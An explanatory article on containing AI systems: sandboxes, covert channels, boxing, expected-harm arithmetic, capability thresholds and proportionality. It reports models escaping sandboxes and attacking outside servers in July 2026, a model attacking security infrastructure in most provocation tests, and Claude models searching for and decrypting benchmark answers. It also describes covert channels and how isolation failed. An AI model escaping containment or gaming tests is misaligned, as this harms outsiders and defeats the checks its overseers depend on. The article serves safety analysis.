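# Containing AI systems: when to isolate them, how strictly, by what means and for how long

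## What containment means and where the idea comes from

AI containment is the practice of restricting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever the system tries to do. It limits harm when the system behaves badly or its developers have misjudged it. Some writers prefer "confinement" or "boxing"; *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have worked since the early 1970s on how to run programs they do not trust. For a long time, people applied it to AI mostly in thought experiments. It became a practical problem when developers began to let language models run code, and an urgent one in July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got onto the internet and broke into another company's servers.

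### A model, its tools and the boundary around them

When someone asks a language model to find a bug in a program, the model produces only text, but some of that text is a request to use a tool, such as to open a file, run tests or fetch a web page. Ordinary software carries out the request on a computer and returns the result as text, and the model then produces its next request. Developers call a model working in such a loop an agent. The arrangement has five parts: the model, the tools it calls, the machine on which the tools run, the network that machine sits on, and the people who read the output. Whoever contains the system draws a line somewhere through these parts. The boundary is that line together with the mechanisms that enforce it.

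The boundary usually goes around the machine. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a program runs with limited access to files, networks and other programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a slide deck. A sandbox may be a container or a virtual machine. A container normally shares the host machine's kernel (the core of the operating system), so a flaw in the kernel can undo the separation. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a layer of software beneath it, the hypervisor, separates it from the hardware and from other virtual machines.

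Network containment controls egress, the traffic that leaves the confined environment. An operator can physically separate the computer from outside networks, creating an air gap, or allow traffic only to destinations on an allowlist. There may also be a gatekeeper, a person who decides what the system may send, receive or do. The narrowest arrangement in the literature is the oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions.

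Containment limits the damage an AI system could do if it fails. Engineers use the term blast radius for the most damage a system could do with the access it has. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, splits the risk of deploying an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, while the possible damage keeps growing with capability and access.

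### Alignment, monitoring and shutdown

Developers use containment alongside other safeguards, and the names vary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment and "security measures", the company's term for limits on what a system can access or affect. Alignment changes what a system tends to do, monitoring tracks what it does, and shutdown stops it.

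Suppose the machine in the bug hunt holds a file of passwords. Alignment training makes the model unlikely to send that file to a stranger. A monitor may notice when the agent opens it. An operator with a stop control can halt the agent, perhaps before the file is sent. Containment means keeping the passwords off that machine or giving the machine no route to the stranger. Anthropic's engineers make the same point when they say that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an attacker or a model finding a route nobody foresaw.

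Measures aimed at the model itself are probabilistic, so they miss some unwanted actions. Anthropic reports that an automated approval feature in Claude Code, its programming agent, catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. Human supervision can fail through inattention. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and Anthropic reports that they paid less attention to each request as the requests piled up. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since it would also be high if nearly all the requests were harmless.

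A boundary can still be broken. It is "hard" only in the sense that its limits do not depend on the model's dispositions, but they still depend on software, which has bugs, and on the openings an operator leaves because the agent would be useless without them. Containment took most of Anthropic's engineering effort in this area and produced many of the most surprising failures.

An off switch acts later than containment, because someone has to give a stop instruction first. In November 2026 OpenAI described a control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of that instruction, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Under the monitoring plan it set out in August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes after suspicious activity surfaced, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the run.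 On those figures, up to an hour could pass before anyone gives the stop instruction, and what the system can do in that hour depends on its containment.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists faced the underlying problem half a century earlier. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data, as when a firm enters its payroll into a rented tax program. Designers already knew how to keep the service away from files the customer had not offered it. But the service might still do its job badly, or pass the customer's data to the service's owner. The customer can use bad results as evidence to claim compensation, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

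Lampson wanted a way to confine any program, even one written to leak, so that it could send information to no program except its caller. He accepted that some programs might not work under confinement, as long as none could leak.

His examples of leaks fall into three classes:

- Storage channels. The service puts data somewhere its owner can read it, in a temporary file for instance. A subtler case arises on systems that forbid anyone to write to a file while another program has it open for reading. By opening and closing the file, the service can signal to an outside program one bit at a time, although it has written nothing.
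- Legitimate channels. The owner has to receive a bill, and the service can encode data in it. A strict format for bills cuts this to a few bits or tens of bits.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all. The service varies its mix of computing and disk use, and another program on the same machine reads the message off the changes in speed.

A signal sent by varying the machine's speed is faint and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding gets the message through as long as the effect on the machine is not zero. Security engineers have since broadened "covert channel" to include storage paths. The broader sense, which covers any path that carries information but was not meant for communication, is the useful one for AI.

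A confined program must first of all keep nothing from one call to the next. Lampson thought that adding a rule of total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program, would be sufficient but impractical, because even asking the operating system to open a file is such a call. He replaced total isolation with transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted by the customer or confined too. For an AI agent, this rule applies to the tools it calls. If the agent can reach a server from its sandbox and that server has its own internet connection, the server is part of the boundary, even if no one has treated it as such. A server of this kind was the weak point in the July 2026 breach.

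Lampson added two more rules for the bill and the machine's load. Under masking, the caller decides what those channels may show. Under enforcement, the operating system makes the program's behavior conform, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. This can waste a lot of computing capacity. A less wasteful approach is to accept some leakage and cap its rate. If a channel carries at most *C* bits per second and the program runs for *T* seconds, at most *C* × *T* bits can leak. At one bit per second, that is 86,400 bits a day, or a little under 11 kilobytes. That may be tolerable for a large database, but a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under five minutes, so whether a cap is low enough depends on the secret it protects.

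Replying to Lampson in 1975, Steven Lipner confirmed that a system can close its storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, while closing the covert ones seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty, according to lecture notes from Purdue University. Lampson himself conceded a deeper difficulty, which is that no rigorous method is likely to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His argument that a trustworthy operating system is possible assumes that his list of examples is complete.

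### From confined programs to boxed AI

Lampson let information flow freely to the caller, which becomes a problem with AI. LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion, defines AI boxing as isolating a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison. Its entry lists two challenges: keeping the AI from interacting with the world and keeping it from convincing its keeper to let it out. The first is Lampson's problem, widened from leaked data to actions of any kind. The second has no counterpart in his paper, because a tax program does not try to persuade its user.

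Early writers were mostly pessimistic about containment. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement was "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil thought intelligence was by nature impossible to control. In role-play experiments, people playing the AI sometimes talked a human gatekeeper into releasing them, which supported this pessimism. These arguments and experiments all concerned superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and no such system existed to test them on.

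In the 2010s a small research programme tried to treat the debate as an engineering problem. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the term "confinement problem" to AI in 2012 and proposed strict limits on what a system could communicate, down to a few multiple-choice answers. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered such measures too burdensome for a competitive project to adopt, and asked whether lighter ones could still reduce the risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at a human level on most cognitive tasks.) The paper graded mechanisms as light, medium or heavy by the burden on developers.

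They use a video game to argue that a container is needed at all. An AI trained only to maximize its score in *Super Mario Brothers* would explore every mechanic of the game, including its bugs. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code, which lets them set the score to the largest number the game can store. If the software around the game can register an even larger number, the AI would have a reason to find and exploit a flaw in that software, which would put it on the host server. It would take each of these steps to raise its score, without having been given a goal of escaping.

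The same reasoning leads to an awkward conclusion about testing. Developers learn about a system's abilities and motives mainly by testing it, so the tests that would show whether testing is safe may not be safe themselves. A container for such tests therefore has to do more than block the internet. Babcock and colleagues wanted it to:

- prevent unintended inputs and outputs;
- keep logs and debugging information out of the system's control;
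- support reliable checks that halt the system when something looks wrong;
- make runs reproducible;
- allow a clean reset of the hardware;
- stop simultaneous experiments from communicating with one another.

An air gap helps with the inputs and outputs but does not protect the integrity of the test data. No software available in 2016 met every requirement on the list.

A year later Babcock and colleagues agreed with the pessimists that containment is not a long-term solution. They saw it as a tool for testing and developing systems with more robust safety properties, such as value learning (the system learns what humans value and furthers it) and corrigibility (the system helps its makers fix its faults, or at least does not resist). A system with both properties would need no container, but developers are unlikely to build one on the first try. This is a good answer to the pessimists,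 because a box that could not hold a superintelligence forever may well hold a weaker system for the length of a test. But it assumes that the testers can judge roughly how capable the system is before they choose the box.

The programme relied on arguments and lists of known software flaws, and had no experiments with dangerous AI to draw on. Its forecasts that AI systems would preserve and copy themselves rested on the "basic AI drives" thesis, which holds that almost any goal gives an advanced system reasons to survive and gather resources. The *Mario* argument assumes much less and has held up better. Anthropic reports that Claude models have left a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were running on in order to decrypt its answer key. This behaviour looks much more like trying to score well than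 trying to survive.

### Training, testing and deployment

A chatbot that returns only text has one main channel to control, its answers, while an agent has whatever channels its operator connects. Anthropic's engineers write that in mid-2025 they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that by May 2026 such access was routine and helped their developers get more done. The exposure also starts long before release. In reinforcement learning (RL) training, a model acts, often with tools, and earns rewards for results, so it is already running code while training is still shaping its behavior.

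Developers know least about a model during training, because its behavior keeps changing and earlier evidence may no longer apply. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. The company therefore relies most heavily on sandboxing and monitoring at this stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and trains its frontier models, the most capable of their time, without live internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Those guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

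Unlike in training, the model stays fixed during testing. But developers run tests because they do not yet know what the model can do, and they may loosen its safeguards to find out. The July 2026 breach happened during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI groups training and testing into one "research" stage, which makes sense for containment because no one can yet rely on the model to behave well during either.

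By the time OpenAI deploys a model, it has test results for it, and from then on it relies more on alignment and system-level controls. It separates internal deployment, where employees use the model for practical work, from external deployment to customers. Deployment also widens the model's access, which inside OpenAI may include the company's Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as IT之家 reports. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks produced failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited use. A clean result on short tests is weaker evidence about a model that works for longer, because the model has more occasions to do something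 unwanted.

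## Deciding whether to confine a system: the size and probability of harm

Confining a system takes money and time, and it keeps the system from doing some useful work. After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, then reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the tighter security it put in place. Its monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. Such measures wouldn't be justified for a spelling checker, because the decision to confine a system depends on how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is.

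### The expected-harm rule

The basic justification for confinement is that it avoids more expected harm than it costs. Let *H* be the harm if things go badly wrong, *p* the probability of that harm if the system runs unconfined, and *q* the probability if it runs confined. Let *C* be the cost of confining it, which includes delay, lost usefulness and, if the system has interests that matter, any cost to the system itself. Confinement lowers the expected harm from *pH* to *qH*, so it pays when

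(*p* − *q*)*H* > *C*.

Suppose a company wants to test a coding agent that could, at worst, cause $10 billion of damage. The company estimates the probability of that damage at 0.5% without a sandbox and 0.05% with one, and the sandbox costs $20 million. The expected harm avoided is 0.45% of $10 billion, or $45 million, which is more than the sandbox costs, so the company should build it.

Dividing both sides by *H* shows that confinement is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of harm by more than *C*/*H*, which here is 0.2 percentage points, or one chance in 500. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, the threshold would be 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000. This is why people who think AI could cause very large harms favor confinement even when they consider those harms unlikely.

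Containment can also reduce the harm a failure does without making failure less likely. If *H*′ is the harm that a confined system could still do, the rule becomes *pH* − *qH*′ > *C*. Suppose the company cannot make its agent less likely to fail, but can restrict its access so that a failure costs at most $1 billion. The expected harm then falls from $50 million to $5 million, the same saving as before.

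The rule compares a confined system with an unconfined one, but a developer can also choose not to run the system at all. In the original example, confinement costs $20 million and still leaves $5 million of expected harm, so no one should run the agent unless its benefits exceed $25 million. With $1 trillion at stake, the $20 million sandbox avoids $4.5 billion of expected harm but leaves $500 million. A developer who only compares the sandbox's cost with the harm it avoids could run a system that should have stayed off.

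A model that is good at breaking into computers is more likely to cause harm if unconfined (a higher *p*), but also more likely to cause harm despite a sandbox (a higher *q*), because the sandbox is software too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling its most dangerous models, warns that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and mitigate all other risks. As *q* approaches *p*, the sandbox avoids less harm, and by the rule it eventually stops being worth using, even though the system is then at its most dangerous. The developer then needs a stronger boundary or should not run the system.

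### When nobody knows the probability

Using the rule requires an estimate of *p*. For a new model, that means estimating at least three things: whether it can do the harm, whether it would try to (or someone would get it to), and whether anything else would stop it.

Developers can test ability most directly, but tests tend to underestimate it. Better prompts and tools may later improve the same model's performance, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI's policy is to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

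Willingness is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests based on the July breach, in which models faced the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests. Astra, its more capable successor, never did. These were simulations built to provoke cheating, so 56% is not a rate for ordinary use. Astra's true rate may also be above zero. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* tests without an incident, so 300 clean tests would be compatible with a rate of 1%. If every attempt led to the full $10 billion loss, the company in the example would need about 1,500 clean tests to conclude that *p* is below its break-even figure.

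The break-even form helps here because the company can use it without knowing whether *p* is 0.5% or 3%. The company only has to judge whether the sandbox would lower the probability by more than one in 500, and people who disagree widely about *p* may still agree on that.

A developer can also confine the system before estimating the risk. Suppose the 0.5% in the example is an average over two possibilities. There is a 10% chance that the agent is dangerous, with a 5% probability of causing the harm, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. Suppose also that a $4 million test inside a temporary sandbox would show which is true. The company would then need the full $20 million sandbox only one time in ten, so its expected cost, including the test, would fall from $20 million to $6 million, while the harm avoided would stay at $45 million. This saving depends on the test telling the two kinds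 of agent apart, which is difficult with current tests, but even an imperfect test can justify a short confinement.

### Irreversible harm, and harm to other people

There is good reason to treat a loss that nobody can ever repair differently from one of the same size that people can repair in a year, although expected-harm arithmetic treats them alike. After a reversible failure, a developer can use what they learned to mend the boundary and try again, but after an irreversible one, that information comes too late. A developer can open a sandbox next month, but cannot take back stolen data or a copied model. When the two sides of the rule are roughly equal, this favors waiting to open the sandbox.

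Delay is not fully reversible either. If a confined model would have found a security flaw in hospital software, the flaw stays open, and an attacker may find it first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives this reason for getting such models to defenders, while also announcing new restrictions on one such model.

The developer bears most of the cost of confinement, but much of the harm would fall on other people. If the developer expects to pay for only a share *s* of the harm, for instance through lawsuits and lost customers, confinement is in its own interest only when *s*(*p* − *q*)*H* > *C*. In the example, *s* must exceed 20/45, or about 44%. A company that expects to bear a tenth of the harm would spend $20 million to reduce its own expected losses by $4.5 million. It might still do so out of conscience or concern for its reputation,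 but a company that counted only its own losses would leave the system unconfined, even though confinement would reduce the total expected harm by $45 million.

Confining a system can also put its developer behind competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, reports that the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI argues for shared safety standards for that reason. The argument holds even though a company in OpenAI's position would naturally want its rivals to bear the same burden.

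Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is sound for misuse, because withholding help that criminals can already get elsewhere prevents less harm, so *p* − *q* is smaller. It is much weaker for a model that acts badly on its own, because a rival's unconfined model does not make OpenAI's model less likely to break into someone's servers.

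### Precaution and very small probabilities

Some people would take a precautionary approach instead of calculating the expected harm. Under this approach, a developer confines any system that could plausibly cause grave harm, and whoever wants to end the confinement has to show that doing so is safe. The best-known statement of the idea comes from environmental policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

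Precaution suits AI in one respect, since it is reasonable to ask for evidence from the developer, who knows most about the system and gains most from its release. But the word "plausibly", read loosely, covers every frontier model and much ordinary software, so it gives no guidance on which to confine first. Delay can also plausibly cause harm, so a strict version of the principle can forbid both confining a system and releasing it. The Rio wording mostly avoids this problem by calling only for cost-effective measures. Precaution works best as a default while evidence is missing. Once there is evidence, the developer has to weigh it, using something like the expected-harm rule.

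If *H* is large enough, the rule seems to justify anything. Suppose someone claims that a chess program has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe worth $1,000 trillion, and that a sandbox would remove the danger. The rule would justify spending up to $100 million on the sandbox, and doubling the size of the imagined catastrophe would double that budget. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

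One reply is that the one-in-ten-million figure has no basis. The rule depends on *p* − *q*, the difference that confinement makes, and if nobody can describe how a chess program would cause the catastrophe, nobody has reason to think that a sandbox would prevent it. OpenAI uses a filter of this kind in its framework, tracking a danger only if the company can identify a causal pathway to severe harm and can measure abilities that correspond closely to that harm.

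Another reply is that someone could just as easily invent a story in which sandboxing the chess program causes the catastrophe. Without evidence for either story, the two cancel out, leaving only the ordinary drawbacks of the sandbox.

A blunter answer is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, say one in 50,000. This is easy to apply but fails when small risks add up. A training run with a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster would fall below the cutoff, yet a developer that did 10,000 such runs would face a nearly 10% chance of at least one disaster. Any cutoff therefore has to apply to everything a developer does over a period, rather than to each run separately.

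Small probabilities can still matter. If there is good evidence that confinement removes a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, it is worth spending up to $100 million on it. The objection is also much less relevant now for models that can hack. The chance that they attack outside systems is no longer speculative, since OpenAI's models did so in July 2026. How bad such an attack could get is still uncertain.

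### Capability thresholds as triggers

Developers decide in advance which abilities would make severe harm possible, test for those abilities, and use the results to determine which safeguards are required. They do not publish values of *p* and *q* for each model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found capability thresholds in the policies of nine out of twelve AI companies and conditions for halting development in eight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

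OpenAI's framework uses a threshold in place of the rule. It calls harm "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For a harm of $200 billion, a $20 million sandbox would break even if it lowered the probability by one in 10,000, so almost any real reduction is worth paying for. To be tracked, the danger must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools available around 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

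OpenAI sets two levels in each of three areas. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention |
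| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Can fully automate AI research and development |

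For containment, the important difference is when safeguards are required. A High model needs security controls during development, but most other safeguards aren't required until deployment. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

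Crossing a threshold does not automatically lead to containment. To show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that the model is unable to act alone, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, or that people and other AI systems would catch it in time. OpenAI can also contain the model, so that it lacks the access it would need to do the harm. Containment is one of the more dependable options for a model still in training, because its values and obedience are still in doubt.

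OpenAI first put the Critical level to real use on August 7, 2026, when it announced after a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the then-unreleased Astra. Without waiting for a firm finding, it moved testing into isolated environments with restricted network and tool access and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework requires.

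The firm finding came on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of that material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it break out of a hardened browser's sandbox and take control of the host machine. That result matters as much for *q* as for *p*, because developers rely on sandboxes to hold such models.

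The threshold did trigger confinement, more than three weeks before OpenAI was sure. Acting early had little downside, and the later evidence justified it. But the framework had not settled how OpenAI should respond. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the responses to Critical capabilities were still unspecified. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, when Astra may already have reached it, the update was still only planned. The company worked out its Critical safeguards over those weeks, after building the model, and judged them sufficient for the release of Astra on September 3. That is a weak way to run a threshold, because a developer that has already built a valuable model has a strong incentive to find its new safeguards good enough.

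Setting the trigger earlier would help. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches its "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added a further set of tracked levels in certain areas. OpenAI now favors a series of thresholds, with developers required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It would base these largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Such a general measure might give warning of dangers nobody thought to test for. But two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in a particular dangerous ability, such as hacking, so OpenAI's plan to use it alongside other tests seems necessary.

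### Blast radius and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Capability thresholds take little account of what a model can access. A model that can exploit any browser is fairly safe on a machine with no network, while a much weaker model can do serious damage if someone gives it the administrator's password. OpenAI partly addresses this by reviewing a model again when its deployment conditions change significantly. Anthropic addresses it more directly by separating the likelihood of a failure (roughly *p*) from its blast radius (roughly *H*), which depends on what the operator connects to the model. Anthropic's engineers note, for instance, that an agent that can only read a database is suitable for far wider use than one that can write to a live system.

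The size and probability of harm can move in opposite directions, as Anthropic has found with its own products. A model that fails half as often but could do ten times the damage carries five times the expected harm.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had too large a blast radius to ship. It expects that releasing similarly capable models more broadly will become appropriate as defenders harden critical systems and safeguards mature, though it adds that some risk will always remain. On this view, the blast radius depends on how well systems are defended as well as on the model. If operators repair the flaws that a model could exploit, the model can do less damage, and a developer might later release it unchanged.

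The Mythos decision also shows the limits of a developer's own sandbox. Anthropic can control the machine on which it tests a model, but once customers have the model, they choose many of the tools and systems it can reach. Withholding the model keeps its access under the developer's control but loses the good it would have done outside. Anthropic acknowledges that this loss grows as agents take on work that once needed a person or a whole team, and argues that the balance eventually favors adoption heavily, provided that developers can make the products safe.

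The argument depends mostly on that proviso. Anthropic's account gives no figures for the blast radius it found too high, the level it would have accepted or the benefits it gave up. An outsider can follow the reasoning but cannot check whether the April decision was too cautious or whether a later release would be too early.

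## Choosing how strict to be: proportionality

A company that has decided to confine a system still has to choose how strictly to do it. It could take away a single password, or put the machine in a locked room with no network cable. Courts and health authorities use a test called proportionality to make a similar choice when they restrict people's freedom.

### The test in law and public health

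Human rights law allows governments to limit many rights, provided that the limits are proportionate. The wording of the test varies between countries. Hong Kong's courts have used four steps since a 2016 planning case, as CLIC's *Proportionality as applied in constitutional challenges* explains. The first is to check that the government has a legitimate aim. The other three concern the measure itself:

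- Suitability: the measure must actually serve the aim.
- Necessity: no milder measure would do as well. Lawyers also call this the least-restrictive-means rule.
- Balance: the burden on the people affected must not outweigh the benefit.

Necessity requires an authority to compare options, so considering only one is not enough. The British Institute of Human Rights' *The Principle of Proportionality* describes the task as identifying the available options and choosing the one that restricts people's rights least while still achieving the aim.

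Public health officials apply the same rule to quarantine and isolation. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden for isolating a man with HIV. Swedish courts had kept him under an isolation order for almost seven years, and he spent about a year and a half of that time confined to a hospital. The court accepted that preventing the spread of HIV was a legitimate aim, but found that the authorities had not considered milder measures before confining him.

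The necessity test rules out a measure only if a milder one works equally well, so it settles fewer cases than it seems to. If home quarantine prevents 95% of infections and detention prevents 99%, detention passes the test. Judges then have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the extra four percentage points of prevention justify locking people up.

### Applying the test to AI

Lawmakers have mostly applied proportionality to AI to protect people from its use, which is a different problem from confining the AI system itself. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets police use live facial recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes, and only when strictly necessary. Developers do vary their safeguards with the risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI adapts its safeguards to each system's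 capabilities, operating environment and level of risk. But that is a general policy, without the separate steps of the legal test. The procedure below and its use in the three cases that follow adapt the legal test and have no official standing.

The adaptation changes where the burden of proof lies. In human rights law, people start out free and the government has to justify each restriction. In computer security, the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, gives a program only the access it needs for its job, so someone has to justify each permission. Least privilege is the better starting point for AI as long as the system has no interests of its own. A coding agent has no right to a network connection, so the burdens that count are those on its users, its developers and anyone who would have benefited from its work.

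The procedure has four steps:

1. List the harms the system could do and who would suffer them.
2. List the access the task needs, including files, tools, network destinations, credentials and contact with other agents.
3. Remove all other access.
4. Compare the result with the next stricter arrangement and the next milder one, and switch if either is better.

The third step is usually the least disruptive, since it removes only what the task can do without. In *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, Tsipursky, a consultant on AI adoption, describes an agent that helps manage a telecoms network. It may read measurements from the equipment and recommend changes, but it needs a person's approval to alter routing, reset credentials, deploy code or spend money. Tsipursky also proposes that permissions expire.

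The fourth step applies the expected-harm rule to small changes, so that a stricter arrangement is worth choosing if the additional harm it avoids exceeds the additional burden. Suppose a company has these options for a coding agent:

| Arrangement | Expected harm per year | Burden per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | $900,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Full access, but a person approves every action | $300,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
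| Sandbox with an open network connection | $400,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Sandbox with an allowlist | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Sandbox with no network | $60,000 | $500,000 | $560,000 |

Approving every action by hand fails the necessity step, because the allowlist costs less and prevents more harm. The sandbox with no network passes that step, since no milder option prevents as much harm, but it fails the balancing step because it would cost $350,000 more than the allowlist and avoid only $40,000 more harm. Replacing the open network connection with the allowlist costs $100,000 and avoids $300,000 of harm, so the company should use the allowlist.

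Comparing one change at a time can mislead when two safeguards only work together. If a sandbox can reach the internet both directly and through a shared server, cutting the direct connection or removing the server achieves little unless the company does both. Each change would look like a waste of money by itself, although the two together might prevent most of the harm. The company should therefore also compare packages of safeguards.

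### A coding assistant on a user's machine

A coding assistant could run malicious code, destroy its user's files or send private data to a stranger. To fix a bug, it needs to read the project, edit some of its files and run commands. The default mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, allows roughly these actions. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), Codex can read files, edit them inside a folder chosen in advance and run local commands within those limits. Anything more, including an ordinary network request, needs the user's approval. Users can adjust the file and network limits. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes these limits for each of the main operating systems.

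The strict default looks about right in theory, but the approvals frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible. Some users respond by switching to Full Access mode, in which the environment enforces no rules. For those users, the strict default fails the suitability step because it has led them to a setup that is less safe than a slightly milder default.

OpenAI had a second AI agent review the actions that cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

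The sample shows that automatic review removes the friction, but not how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused. OpenAI claims only that the reviewer catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped. Automatic review is probably still a good trade for an ordinary project, since the sandbox contains most of the actions. It is a poor one on a machine that also stores patient records or the passwords to a live system, where the user should move the sensitive files elsewhere or run the assistant in a separate virtual machine.

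### A model tested for hacking ability

When developers test how well a model can hack, the people at risk are mostly outsiders. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler comparing the July breach to a new airplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

The test requires attack tools, somewhere to run code and purpose-built target machines, but rarely the live internet. OpenAI now considers live access unnecessary for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The model doesn't need real credentials either, and it needs contact with other agents only if the test is about teamwork.

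The test needs a model without its normal safeguards, so the sandbox has to be stronger than it would be for the same model in ordinary use. Keeping the model's usual refusals switched on might allow a weaker sandbox, but the test would then underestimate what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

OpenAI's isolation was inadequate in July. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* reports a conference talk by Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur. In his view, the isolation was a software setting that turned off the internet on a shared cloud computer, and one overlooked service defeated it. OpenAI had left in place access that the task did not need, which the third step of the procedure is meant to catch.

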